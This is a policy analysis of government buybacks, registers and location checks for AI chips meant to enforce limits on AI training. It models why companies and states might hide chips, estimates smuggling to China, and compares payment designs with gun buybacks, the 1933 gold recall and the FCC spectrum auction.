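Once the design was ready, production would be the next bottleneck. At the 2026 rate, factories would need about 21 months to replace the capacity of the whole October 2026 stock, even if every new chip went to someone handing in an old one. Refitting would avoid this delay and should cost much less. Aarne and Petrie use 5 to 10 percent of a chip's cost as an example of what the security hardware might add. At 10 percent of the B300's price per H100-equivalent, refitting the whole stock would cost about $60 billion, compared with about $600 billion for new chips. But a device added to an old server might be easier to bypass than one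 built into a new chip.

Governments could also require the device only in new chips and let the old ones wear out. If capacity kept growing at Epoch's rate, unguarded chips would make up less than half of the world's capacity after about seven months and less than a tenth after two years. But the number of unguarded chips, which matters more than their share, would fall much more slowly. Chips sold in October 2026 could stay in use until 2032 if they last six years, so a trade-in would gain the most by replacing those.

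The government should match the old chips' capacity in H100-equivalents rather than replace them one for one, because replacing every H100 with a B300 would multiply the owners' capacity by two and a half. Even then, a free exchange would be generous, since owners of the stock at the end of 2025 would have received new hardware worth about $350 billion for chips worth between $240 billion and $295 billion. The government could ask them to pay the difference, much as buyers in 2009 paid most of the price of their new cars.

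Owners might also respond to the rules in unexpected ways, as car buyers did when they chose cheaper models. A cloud company that didn't want the guarantee processor could take many smaller chips, each just below the threshold for requiring one, and connect them. Aarne and Petrie expect governments to keep renegotiating such thresholds and perhaps to tighten the limits on clusters of chips without the processor.

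If refitting workshops could handle only some of the stock at first, they should start with the newest chips. Those shipped since January 2025 make up about four fifths of the world's capacity and will stay useful the longest. Many of the H100s sold in 2023 would be near the end of their useful lives by the time a refit was ready.

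## Why owners would hide chips and how many could stay hidden

When a government orders owners to sell their AI chips, some may secretly keep a few. A good price and a real risk of punishment would probably persuade most companies to sell, but neither is likely to persuade a government that wants a secret AI project. Many chips have already gone missing. By one central estimate, smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 despite American export controls. A search might also miss a secret data centre with fewer than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, even if its owner did nothing to disguise it.

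### When it pays to surrender

Let *V* be what a chip is worth to its owner in hidden use, *d* the chance that the authorities find it, and *F* the fine. An owner who gets caught loses the chip and pays the fine. An owner who cares only about money will therefore surrender the chip if the payment is at least

*(1 − d)V − dF*

The table shows the lowest acceptable payment with a fine of $50,000 per chip.

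| Value in hidden use | Chance of detection | Lowest acceptable payment |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 5 percent | $35,500 |
| $40,000 | 10 percent | $31,000 |
| $40,000 | 30 percent | $13,000 |
| $40,000 | 45 percent | Nothing |
| $80,000 | 30 percent | $41,000 |

A value of $40,000 is well above the $25,000 that Nvidia charged for an H100, but buyers have paid such prices for forbidden chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 smuggled H100s. That is $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server's cost.

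The last row shows what could happen if scarcity doubled the value of hidden chips. In 2026, some buyers were already offering double the regular price to secure supplies for making chips, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank.

With *V* at $40,000, each extra percentage point in the chance of detection lowers the minimum payment an owner would accept by $900. Generous compensation can therefore replace a lot of policing. In the earlier example of a chip that falls from $30,000 to $5,000 when a pause begins, an owner offered $30,000 would surrender it if the chance of detection was above 11 percent, but an owner offered $5,000 would do so only if the chance was above 39 percent.

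Higher fines could also partly replace policing. If the government paid nothing for chips and found only 5 percent of hidden ones, the fine would have to be $760,000 per chip to deter hiding. Many owners could not pay that, and a court might refuse to impose it.

The formula leaves out time. If inspectors have a 10 percent chance of finding a chip each year, the cumulative chance reaches 27 percent after three years and 47 percent after six. But an owner caught in the third year has already used the chip for more than two years, so hiding it is more attractive than the formula implies. The decision also depends on the owner's estimate of the risk. If many owners hide chips at once, investigators will have less time for each owner, and the risk will fall for all of them.

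### Companies, dealers and individuals

A large cloud company has little to gain from hiding chips. It earns money by renting chips to the public, and it couldn't openly rent out hidden ones. Its accounts list the chips, lenders may have claims on them, and many employees know where they are. It would also risk losing contracts and licences worth far more than a fine. Suppose it hid 1,000 chips worth $40,000 each, and discovery would cost it $5 billion, or $5 million per chip. Even a 1 percent chance of detection would then mean an expected loss of $50,000 per chip, which is $10,000 more than the chip is worth.

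Start-ups close to bankruptcy face different incentives because they can't pay large fines. If a company has no assets beyond its chips, *F* is close to zero, and the company would want $28,000 rather than $13,000 at a 30 percent chance of detection. Its managers might still fear prison, but the formula can include that only if someone assigns it a dollar value.

Some AI companies would also value chips far above their resale price because they can't do their research without them. IFP's *The H20 Problem* quotes the chief executive of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, as saying, "Money has never been the problem for us," and blaming bans on advanced chips instead. He was talking about export controls, but a company that is short of chips rather than money might turn down a buyback offer that a cloud company would accept.

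Dealers care mainly about price. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling to China, says smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charged. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while the US agency responsible for export controls had an annual enforcement budget of about $55 million.

Dealers also risk penalties, which CNAS says could have exceeded $200 million in each of several smuggling cases from 2024. A $200 million penalty on the 2,400-chip order would come to about $83,000 per chip. If the government offered nothing for the chips, a dealer who expected to sell them for $50,000 each would still keep them unless he thought his chance of being caught was above 38 percent. But dealers have no other use for the chips, so a government that matched the illegal price could probably buy most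 of their stock.

Few individuals own more than the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft treaty would leave alone. Some hobbyists might refuse on principle to hand over their chips, whatever the price. The main danger is that someone could buy chips from many individuals and assemble a larger cluster.

### When a government hides chips

The formula is of little use when the chip owner is a government. A state that sells chips to its own buyback programme pays itself, and nobody can fine it in the ordinary sense. Hidden chips could also be worth far more to a state than any market price. Suppose a government thinks a secret project with 100,000 chips would give it a military advantage worth $100 billion, or $1 million per chip. At a 30 percent chance of detection and a fine of $50,000 per chip, the government would want $685,000 for each chip, more than 27 times the normal price of an H100.

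Other countries would need to threaten harm worth about $2.3 million per chip, or $233 billion in total, to deter that government without paying it. Only severe sanctions or military action could do that much damage, and the government might doubt that those countries would carry out the threat.

A government with no plans to build superintelligence could also hide chips, either as insurance in case the agreement collapsed or because it suspected its rival of hiding some too. Friedman argues that Chinese leaders might understand the dangers of AI and still prefer a weaker system that they control to a stronger international one. He adds that monitoring can catch violations but can't give a state a reason to stay in an agreement as the balance of power changes. Paying more for the chips wouldn't give a state that reason either.

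The US and Chinese governments would also be better able to hide chips than companies. One commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* expected both governments to be able to run covert projects with more computing power and knowledge than outsiders have. A government controls its police, secret budgets and access to military sites, so a domestic buyback agency might never learn of such a project.

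The modelling behind Plan A, the slowdown recommended in that scenario, gives one of the few published estimates of what a state could hide. It assumes that a covert Chinese project would have about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. Even if officials prepared competently in advance, the project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that leading AI companies had before the agreement. The modellers give it roughly a 10 percent chance of secretly building AI that surpasses top human experts before 2040.

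That low chance depends partly on the rest of Plan A, including close monitoring of legal AI research. The assumed 500,000 H100-equivalents would be 0.25 percent of the world total in 2029, but 1.4 percent of the October 2026 total, which was roughly 36 million on the lower estimate. If the world's other chips were shut down or destroyed, the same hidden project could become the largest in the world. Each missing chip therefore matters more under a strict pause than under Plan A, where monitored companies keep most of the computing power.

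### Chips that have already gone missing

The best evidence on hidden stocks comes from American export controls, which have banned sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's. That much capacity would have cost about $11 billion new at the B300's price.

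Every smuggled chip must leave a legitimate supply chain and reach a user in China, so Epoch used both ends to estimate how many there were. At the supply end, it added up the chips that indictments and news reports described as diverted or missing in 2024 and 2025, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure because some accusations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scaled it up to include undetected smuggling.

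That last step affects the estimate most. Epoch's central assumption is that about a quarter of the smuggling has come to light, based partly on detection rates of 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. Its main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent, though a note puts the upper end at 60 percent. This method produced a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

For the market-side estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year. It assumed 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips, and then allowed for buyers who bypass dealers. The median estimate was about 700,000 chips. Epoch ran many simulations with random values from these ranges and averaged the two sets of results, giving more weight to the supply side. Because both sets include a few extremely high totals,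 averaging pulled the combined median towards the higher estimate.

A quarter would also be a plausible starting point for *d* in the surrender formula. At that rate, the owner of a chip worth $40,000 in hidden use would sell it for $17,500. But if smuggling is discovered after the chips have reached China, their new owners don't necessarily lose anything. A buyback agency would have to find the chips themselves, which is harder than finding out that someone once diverted them.

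Other estimates are broadly similar, but they are not independent. CNAS put the number smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000 chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch gets about 169,000 for the same year, but it based much of its market calculation on the CNAS model. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, who also started from the CNAS figure, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025.

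CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. Among sellers who gave a quantity, those selling servers advertised about 1,200 chips on average, and those selling individual cards about 400. Together the listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls this data patchy and probably unreliable, because sellers may exaggerate and several may advertise the same chips. A Chinese start-up founder separately guessed in 2024 that the country had more than 100,000 H100s.

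Prosecutors have described some very large cases, though most of the allegations are unproven. In the biggest, the US Justice Department accuses several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of helping to divert $2.5 billion worth of servers, which Epoch converts to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment explicitly says that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. In a much smaller case, involving a company called Hao Global, a plea deal indicates that 1,776 chips reached China. Singapore has arrested three people on suspicion of diverting servers worth $390 million.

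Another large entry in Epoch's list shows how hard it is to tell a missing chip from a smuggled one. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch counts the other 50,000 as possibly smuggled, though its model allows for none of them having gone to China.

Smugglers have also responded strongly to incentives. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. After the US government restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025, smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into the country by July, the Financial Times reported. A buyback that offered much less than the black-market price would give dealers a similar reason to look for other buyers.

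These chips are missing mainly from American records. Selling them is legal inside China, and dealers advertise them online, so the Chinese government could probably trace many of them. If Beijing sincerely supported a buyback, it could ask companies to declare smuggled chips and promise not to punish those that did. If it wanted a secret reserve, it would already have hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents that the United States could not confidently count.

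### How small a hidden site could be

Once an agreement began, each side would want to find chips that the other had not declared. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that investigators could still find most undeclared sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody was trying to conceal them. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, so investigators would have to check far more buildings to find them. If an owner did try to hide a site, they say, nobody could rule out one of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site near the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

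The 10,000 figure is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten take it from a single analysis of satellite images. That analysis found every data centre in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts and missed the smaller ones, but the sample included only four of those. Intelligence agencies may have better methods, and former employees may report sites that satellite images would not reveal.

Sales records cover much more of the stock than satellite searches do. According to the same paper, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It has identified the buildings that hold just 15 percent of the chips, partly because it looked only for large sites. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, it attributes 1.12 million to China. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think more research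 could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

A million chips could fill 100 sites of 10,000 each. Probably only a few of the missing chips are in secret clusters, and most may belong to ordinary companies that have never been asked about them. Requiring owners to declare their chips would settle many of these cases. Investigators could then concentrate on sales with no matching declaration.

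The danger of an undiscovered site depends on the training limit. MIRI's draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* lists three other proposals with outright bans, one above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^27. The table shows how quickly a hidden site could break each limit, again assuming 8-bit arithmetic and half the hardware's theoretical speed.

| Training limit | Site with 10,000 H100-equivalents | Site with 100,000 H100-equivalents |
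|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 28 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 10^27 FLOP | 3.2 years | 117 days |

A forum post about the paper, *Is a pause enforceable?*, concludes that governments could enforce a pause as long as a forbidden training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. How many chips a run needs depends on how long the violator is willing to wait. Under MIRI's limit, a site too small to find reliably could finish a forbidden run in little more than a day. Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, the same site would need over three years, which would give inspectors and informants more time to find it but would also allow legal training to go much further.

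Better algorithms would also bring more sites below the detection limit. At the threefold yearly gain assumed earlier, a task that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need about 11,000 in two years. An agreement that was enforceable at first could therefore become unenforceable even if nobody acquired another chip.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if authorities track every new chip from the factory, they need to search only for chips that were already missing when the agreement began. A hidden site could not easily replace chips as they broke down, so the missing stock would shrink. This would take several years if chips last as long as their owners assume in their accounts.

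According to Friedman, Plan A aims for declarations covering about 99 percent of the world's AI computing power. One percent of the October 2026 stock is 360,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 36 undeclared sites of 10,000 each. Even perfect monitoring of the declared chips would not reveal the undeclared ones. Friedman also points out that each side would have to trust the other's declaration of how much it owned at the start.

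### When part of the stock goes uncounted

Small counting errors matter much more when countries plan to destroy most of their chips. In the earlier example of a 90 percent cut, a country should keep 10 of its 100 units of computing capacity but keeps 15 because its rival never counted five.

The result is slightly different if the agreement requires the country to destroy 90 percent of the units it has declared. It would destroy 85.5 of its 95 declared units and keep the other 9.5 plus the five hidden ones, for a total of 14.5. The next table uses the simpler version, in which the agreement sets a fixed number of units to remain.

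| Agreed cut | Units that should remain | Units that do remain | Excess over the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 70 | 75 | 7 percent |
| 50 percent | 50 | 55 | 10 percent |
| 90 percent | 10 | 15 | 50 percent |
| 99 percent | 1 | 6 | 500 percent |

A 5 percent error in estimating the number of chips is probably tolerable if the aim is to cut that number by a third or a half. Ryan Greenblatt, who proposed mutual destruction of chips, thought intelligence agencies could achieve that accuracy, but public estimates are much less precise. For example, two outside estimates of Huawei's chip production in 2025 differed by 50 percent.

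China's smuggled chips could cause a far larger error. Epoch AI's figures imply that at the end of 2025 China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and domestic production, plus roughly 660,000 from smuggling. If China kept all the smuggled chips and destroyed 90 percent of the rest, it would have about 780,000 left, or 42 percent of its real total. American negotiators would know about the smuggling and demand that the count include smuggled chips. But Epoch's range for those chips is 1.3 million wide, so the negotiators couldn't easily tell an honest declaration from a false one.

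The same percentage error in both counts would also favour the country with more chips. If 87 percent of the October 2026 stock was in the United States and 11 percent in China, as assumed earlier, then 5 percent of the American stock was about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or about 40 percent of the Chinese stock. Chinese negotiators could reasonably insist on a more accurate count of American chips than of Chinese ones.

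Overcounting is dangerous too. If the United States overestimated China's stock, it would demand chips that did not exist and might treat an honest declaration as cheating. The same could happen to a company whose chips had burned out or been scrapped without paperwork, so a missing chip does not by itself prove that its owner is hiding it.

### What gun buybacks and the gold recall collected

Governments have often recalled goods without knowing how many were in private hands. Australia banned most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in April 1996. Over about a year, owners handed in roughly 650,000 guns, and the government paid them more than A$300 million. Several states had never required owners to register all their rifles and shotguns, so nobody knew how many banned guns existed. A common estimate is that the buyback removed about a fifth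 of all privately owned guns, but this doesn't show how many owners complied, because many privately owned guns were still legal.

New Zealand banned most semi-automatic guns after the Christchurch mosque attacks in March 2019. The government paid owners a little over NZ$100 million for about 60,000 of them. Earlier estimates of the number of newly banned guns had ranged from about 55,000 to 240,000, so owners may have surrendered anywhere from a quarter of the guns to nearly all of them.

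The American gold recall of 1933 was stricter. President Franklin Roosevelt ordered people to deliver most of their gold coins, bullion and gold certificates to banks by 1 May, at the official price of $20.67 an ounce. They could keep up to $100 worth, as well as rare coins. Anyone who wilfully disobeyed risked a fine of up to $10,000 and ten years in prison.

Official statistics still showed about $287 million in gold coins outside the Treasury and banks in January 1934, roughly half of what they had shown early in 1933. Officials then removed those coins from the count. Some people had certainly hoarded gold, but other coins had gone abroad, been melted down into jewellery or disappeared years earlier. Nobody could subtract the gold that came in from the gold on the books and learn how many Americans had broken the law.

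AI chips are easier to count than guns or gold. Nearly all of them are only a few years old, a handful of companies designed them, and researchers have used public information to trace more than three quarters of them to an owner. A government could demand the makers' sales records before announcing a price. Guns and gold also last for decades, so an owner who hid them could wait for the law to change. But a chip hidden for six years would probably be worth very little unless the pause had stopped companies from making better ones.

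The gold recall also shows how a government can reward people who disobey it. In January 1934, months after most law-abiding owners had sold their gold at $20.67 an ounce, the government raised the price to $35. Consider an owner who foresaw the increase, could sell hidden gold abroad at the new price, and risked only confiscation. By the surrender formula, he would have done better to hide his gold unless he thought the chance of getting caught was at least 41 percent. The threat of fines and prison would have lowered that threshold. If a government bought chips at today's price and then halted production, people who had hidden theirs could profit in the same way.

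## How payments could be designed to bring chips in

A government buying back AI chips should probably publish a price for each year of useful life a chip has left, and check every chip against its maker's sales records. It should collect those records before announcing a price, which would give owners a reason to falsify them. An auction could work for some of the chips, but a few companies own so many that they could drive up the price if the government tried to buy most of them. Congress is close to passing a law that would help locate chips abroad, and the Senate has passed a bill to reward people who report smuggling.

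### Five ways to set the price

The simplest design is a fixed price for each model, such as $12,000 for any H100. The government only needs to know roughly what the model sells for, but owners will bring in their worst chips first.

The government could instead start with a high price and cut it every month. An owner who waits a month earns about $580 more from an H100, on the earlier assumption of $1 an hour for 7,000 hours a year. Owners would therefore gain by waiting if the price fell by $300 a month, and by selling quickly if it fell by $1,000. For this to work, owners would also have to believe that Congress won't raise the price later, as the US government did with gold in 1934.

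In a reverse auction, sellers compete by accepting lower and lower prices. Owners show what their chips are worth to them by when they drop out, so the government doesn't need to know this beforehand. The auction requires many independent sellers.

Another option is to let owners declare what their chips are worth, charge them a yearly fee on that value, and give the government the right to buy at it. Economists call this a Harberger tax, after Arnold Harberger, who proposed something similar for property in the 1960s. Suppose a chip is worth *V* to its owner, who declares a value of *S*. The government charges a fee at rate *t* and buys the chip with probability *p*, which falls as *S* rises. The owner's expected gain is

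*p × (S − V) − t × S*

If an owner raises an honest declaration by one dollar, the expected gain from a sale rises by *p* and the fee rises by *t*. Owners therefore do best by declaring honestly only when *t* equals *p*. A government that plans to buy about 5 percent of chips each year would need a fee of about 5 percent. To buy all of them, it would have to charge 100 percent, which makes the design useless for a complete buyback.

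The government could require a deposit on new chips, like the deposit on a bottle. The buyer would pay an extra sum, and whoever eventually surrendered the chip would get it back. At Nvidia's 2026 sales of more than $60 billion a quarter, a 10 percent deposit would collect about $6 billion every three months. The government could also return the money in yearly instalments to owners who prove they still have the chip, and it would then learn that a chip had gone missing when an instalment went unclaimed. However, chips already in use carry no deposit.

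| Design | What the government needs to know | How owners could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price per model | The model's market value | Hand in worn and broken chips |
| Price that falls with time | What a chip earns each month | Wait, if they expect Congress to give in |
| Reverse auction | How to compare different chips | Withhold some chips to raise the price of the rest |
| Self-declared value | The chance that it will buy a given chip | Declare too much when a purchase is certain |
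| Deposit | Which chips carry one | Return fakes, or the same chip twice |

### What happened when television stations sold their channels

In the largest American reverse auction of this kind, the government bought television channels. Mobile phone companies wanted the frequencies, and in 2012 Congress let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) pay stations to give them up. The auction ran from March 2016 to March 2017.

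The FCC first offered each station a price based on how many people the station reached and how much it interfered with others. The highest was $900 million, for a station in New York. The FCC then lowered the prices in rounds, and stations could leave the auction after each cut. A station that left kept broadcasting, but the FCC could move it to another channel to pack the remaining stations closer together. Before each cut to a station's price, software checked whether there would still be room for the station if it left. If there wasn't, the price froze and the FCC had to buy the station at that price.

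Phone companies then bid for the frequencies. If they offered less than the stations wanted, the FCC tried to clear less spectrum and ran both auctions again, which it had to do three times.

| Attempt | Spectrum to be cleared | Stations' price | Phone companies' bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 megahertz | $86.4 billion | $23.1 billion |
| 2 | 114 megahertz | $54.6 billion | $21.5 billion |
| 3 | 108 megahertz | $40.3 billion | $19.7 billion |
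| 4 | 84 megahertz | $10.1 billion | $19.8 billion |

When the FCC bought back broadcast spectrum from television stations, reducing its target by a third cut the cost by almost 90 percent. It paid 175 stations an average of $57 million each, and the largest payment was $304 million. Most of these stations stayed on the air, usually by sharing another station's channel. Chip owners might sell their hardware more readily if they could rent time on monitored computers afterwards.

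The FCC had a holdout problem because some stations were hard to do without. A company with several stations in one region could withdraw one early, which used up a channel and froze the price of its other stations sooner. While the auction was under way, the economist Ulrich Doraszelski and his co-authors estimated that this could raise the government's costs by about a fifth.

This would be a bigger danger with chips, because five American companies own so many of them that no auction could buy half without some of theirs. To buy more than about three quarters, the government would need some of Google's, so Google could hold out for the opening price. The FCC could accept a smaller target, but a government that needs nearly all the chips would have to rely on compulsory purchase if the auction failed.

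### Three owners and 3,000 chips

Suppose three companies each own 1,000 H100s. The first company's chips are new, with six years of use left. The second's are three years old, with three years left. The third's are also three years old but no longer work. At the replacement cost used earlier, a new chip is worth $17,000, a working three-year-old chip $8,500 and a broken one almost nothing.

The government wants 2,000 chips. If it offers a fixed $12,000 per chip, the owner of the broken chips and the owner of the old ones will both sell immediately. The government will spend $24 million and get 1,000 working chips. If the price starts at $12,000 and falls by $1,000 a month, the government will get the same chips on the first day for the same money.

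In an auction that opens at $20,000 per chip, the owner of the new chips drops out when the price falls below $17,000. The auction then stops because only 2,000 chips remain on offer, and the other two owners each receive about $17 million. Under self-declaration, the owner of the broken chips could name a price just below $17,000 and still be among the two cheapest sellers.

Testing the chips would screen out broken ones. Inspectors could run each chip at full load for a day and check its speed, memory and connections to other chips. A long test is needed because some chips fail only under sustained use.

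The next table shows the cost with and without the test. The last design in the table pays $2,833 ($17,000 divided by six) for each year of remaining life. The totals for self-declared values leave out the fees.

| Design | Any 2,000 chips | 2,000 working chips |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price per model | $24 million for broken and old | $34 million |
| Falling price | $24 million for broken and old | $34 million |
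| Reverse auction | $34 million for broken and old | $40 million |
| Self-declared value | Up to $25.5 million for old and broken | Whatever the owners declare |
| Deposit of $2,500 | $2.5 million at once for broken, as much again in two years for old | $5 million, but over about five years |
| Price per remaining year | $17 million to $25.5 million for broken and one other | $25.5 million |

The auction costs more with the test because the government now needs both remaining owners to sell, so neither has any reason to accept less than the opening price. The fixed price has to rise to $17,000 to attract the new chips, so the government pays twice what the old ones are worth. Paying by remaining life avoids this overpayment, at least if a chip loses the same amount of value every year.

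If factories stopped making chips, a schedule based on a six-year life would offer the owners of old chips too little.

To pay by age, the government must know when each chip was sold. It could check the chip's serial number against the maker's records, which would also catch fakes and chips already surrendered. Labels are easy to swap, and smugglers already relabel chips, but modern GPUs have a secret cryptographic key that inspectors could use to confirm a working chip's identity. They would have to examine broken chips by hand.

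The government should still pay something for broken chips, as MIRI's draft treaty suggests, so that nobody repairs them for secret use. But too low a price would encourage wasteful repairs. If an old working chip earned $8,500, a broken one earned $500 and a repair cost $2,000, the owner would make $6,000 more by repairing the chip before handing it in, and the government would then shred it. Under a deposit scheme, broken chips should earn the full refund, because the aim is to account for every chip.

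### Building the register first

The register would list every chip's serial number, model, sale date, owner and location. In a 2024 summary of its work on chip registration, the research group Convergence Analysis argued that the US government could start with only two or three companies, because Nvidia and AMD made more than 95 percent of the high-end AI chips sold. A complete register would now also need to cover Google and Amazon, which supply much of the world's AI computing capacity and use many of their own chips.

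Later sales are harder to record. American exporters already have to report some transfers of military technology, but Convergence Analysis found no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale between them. The United States could threaten to cut off companies that refused, though allies would probably object to so much American surveillance. The group also warned that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency responsible for export controls, had too little money for the job.

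A register alone would not be enough to find smuggled chips. Smugglers often buy through shell companies in countries such as Malaysia. These companies then disappear, so the maker's records would end with a company that no longer exists. But investigators would at least know which chips to look for.

### Checking where chips are

A server at a known location can send a signal to an internet-connected chip and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A reply after 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal had to go there and back. Slow equipment can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not nearer. Someone could still fake a chip's location by copying its secret key to another device, and a chip that is switched off doesn't reply.

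Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites estimates that the software update for location verification might cost less than $1 million and that the system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would therefore cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s.

The chip industry has been less encouraging. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who supports tracking, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.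 At the end of November, Nvidia announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its chip-tracking software.

Foster is a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, which would require such checks for exported chips. Members introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The Senate then included it in its version of the annual defence bill, as The Korea Times reported in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the last senator whose approval it needed agreed to keep it in the final version, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. As of 4 December 2026, Congress had yet to publish and pass that version. The act will probably become law, because Congress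 has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), proposed in June, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for AI chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The department could choose periodic inspections, a declaration by a trusted company that it still has its chips, timed signals, or another reliable method. It could also choose to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. The amendment does not direct the department to require kill switches or changes to the hardware. The final wording may differ from the June text, although Eastland's sources say the latest changes were minimal.

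The main gap for a buyback is that the requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States, which probably has most of the world's AI computing capacity. They also seem to leave out chips that are already abroad unless someone moves them again. Congress would need to pass another law to register most of the chips it might want to buy.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by Rehman (2026), criticises the version of the bill that the House committee approved. Periodic inspections might give owners time to move chips before the inspectors arrive, so she wants random or short-notice visits. She also objects that the first deadline has grown from 180 days to a year, and that improved mechanisms might not become compulsory for about four years. Rehman has no legal training, but these points follow from the bill's text. The department could still act before the deadlines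 and order surprise visits itself. Her argument for making the record compulsory is especially relevant here, because negotiators could later use the record to verify a treaty.

By June the text had also become weaker on reporting. The committee's version would have made companies report chips whose location they couldn't confirm, while Huizenga's only lets the department require such reports.

### Offering an amnesty

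Someone who already holds chips illegally may be afraid to surrender them. By the surrender formula, an honest owner whose chip is worth $40,000 in hidden use would accept $13,000 if the chance of detection was 30 percent and the fine was $50,000. But if the owner had to pay the fine on coming forward, the government would have to offer at least

*(1 − d) × (V + F) = 70% × ($40,000 + $50,000) = $63,000*

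An amnesty removes the extra $50,000. It costs the government almost nothing in cash, except for fines that it would otherwise have collected.

The amnesty should have a firm deadline, perhaps 90 days after the buyback opens, followed by higher penalties. If the government extended the deadline repeatedly, owners would learn to wait. The government should also promise not to use a declaration as evidence against the person who made it, because otherwise lawyers would advise their clients not to declare their chips.

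### Paying informants

A large hidden site needs technicians, electricians and managers, any of whom could report it. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who report export control violations. According to *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, from Senator Mike Rounds' office, an informant could receive 10 to 30 percent of the fines the government collected. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the informant every 30 days.

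*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* adds that BIS would have 120 days to set up a secure website for reports and that employers could not punish staff for using it. According to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, the House version would pay an award only after a fine of more than $1 million has been collected, but it would let foreigners claim one. Including foreigners is useful because much of the smuggling takes place abroad.

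The Senate passed the bill without objection on 20 May 2026, as Bill Sponsor's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* records. The House does not appear to have voted on it, and it was not among the three chip bills that Eastland listed in the defence package. If the House doesn't pass it before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Informants have some other options in the meantime, including a Justice Department pilot programme, according to The National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations*.

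The bill's formula would only partly suit a buyback. If the government fined a company $50,000 for each of 1,000 hidden chips, an informant would get between $5 million and $15 million. But the informant would get nothing if the company went bankrupt before paying, or if the site belonged to a foreign government. The fine for a cluster of 16 chips would also be only $800,000, below the House version's $1 million minimum.

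A buyback agency should pay informants for each chip it recovers, whether or not it collects a fine. At $2,000 per H100, someone who exposed a site with 10,000 of them would earn $20 million. New chips with the same capacity would cost $170 million. The reward should shrink if the informant delays, because otherwise an employee might wait for the site to grow before reporting it.

### Buying chips to sell them back

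If companies expect a buyback, they may buy more chips beforehand. Before the television auction, three investment firms similarly bought dozens of stations, many of them small and unprofitable. A fixed price per chip model would make buying ahead especially tempting. A company could buy an H100 for $25,000, earn $7,000 from it in a year, and then sell it to the government for $25,000.

Paying by remaining life would stop most of that. But a company that fears a ban on AI training would normally order fewer chips, and a government promise of compensation would let it keep ordering as though there were no risk. At the sales assumed earlier for 2026, even three months of ordinary purchases would add about 5 million H100-equivalents to the stock.

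The usual safeguard is to pay the full price only for chips sold before a cutoff date, such as the day the government announced negotiations. The government could use the makers' records to tell which chips qualified. It should also ask for proof that an owner had held the chips for some time, as cash for clunkers required a year of insurance and registration. That would discourage dealers from importing old chips just to sell them to the programme.

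A cutoff date solves only part of the problem, because rumours would start before any announcement, and the government might still owe market value if it seized later chips or contracts for chips on order.

Owners of those later chips would also have more reason to hide them, especially if the government paid nothing. Paying a reduced price for them would be safer, and restricting new sales from the day the government announces the cutoff would be safer still.

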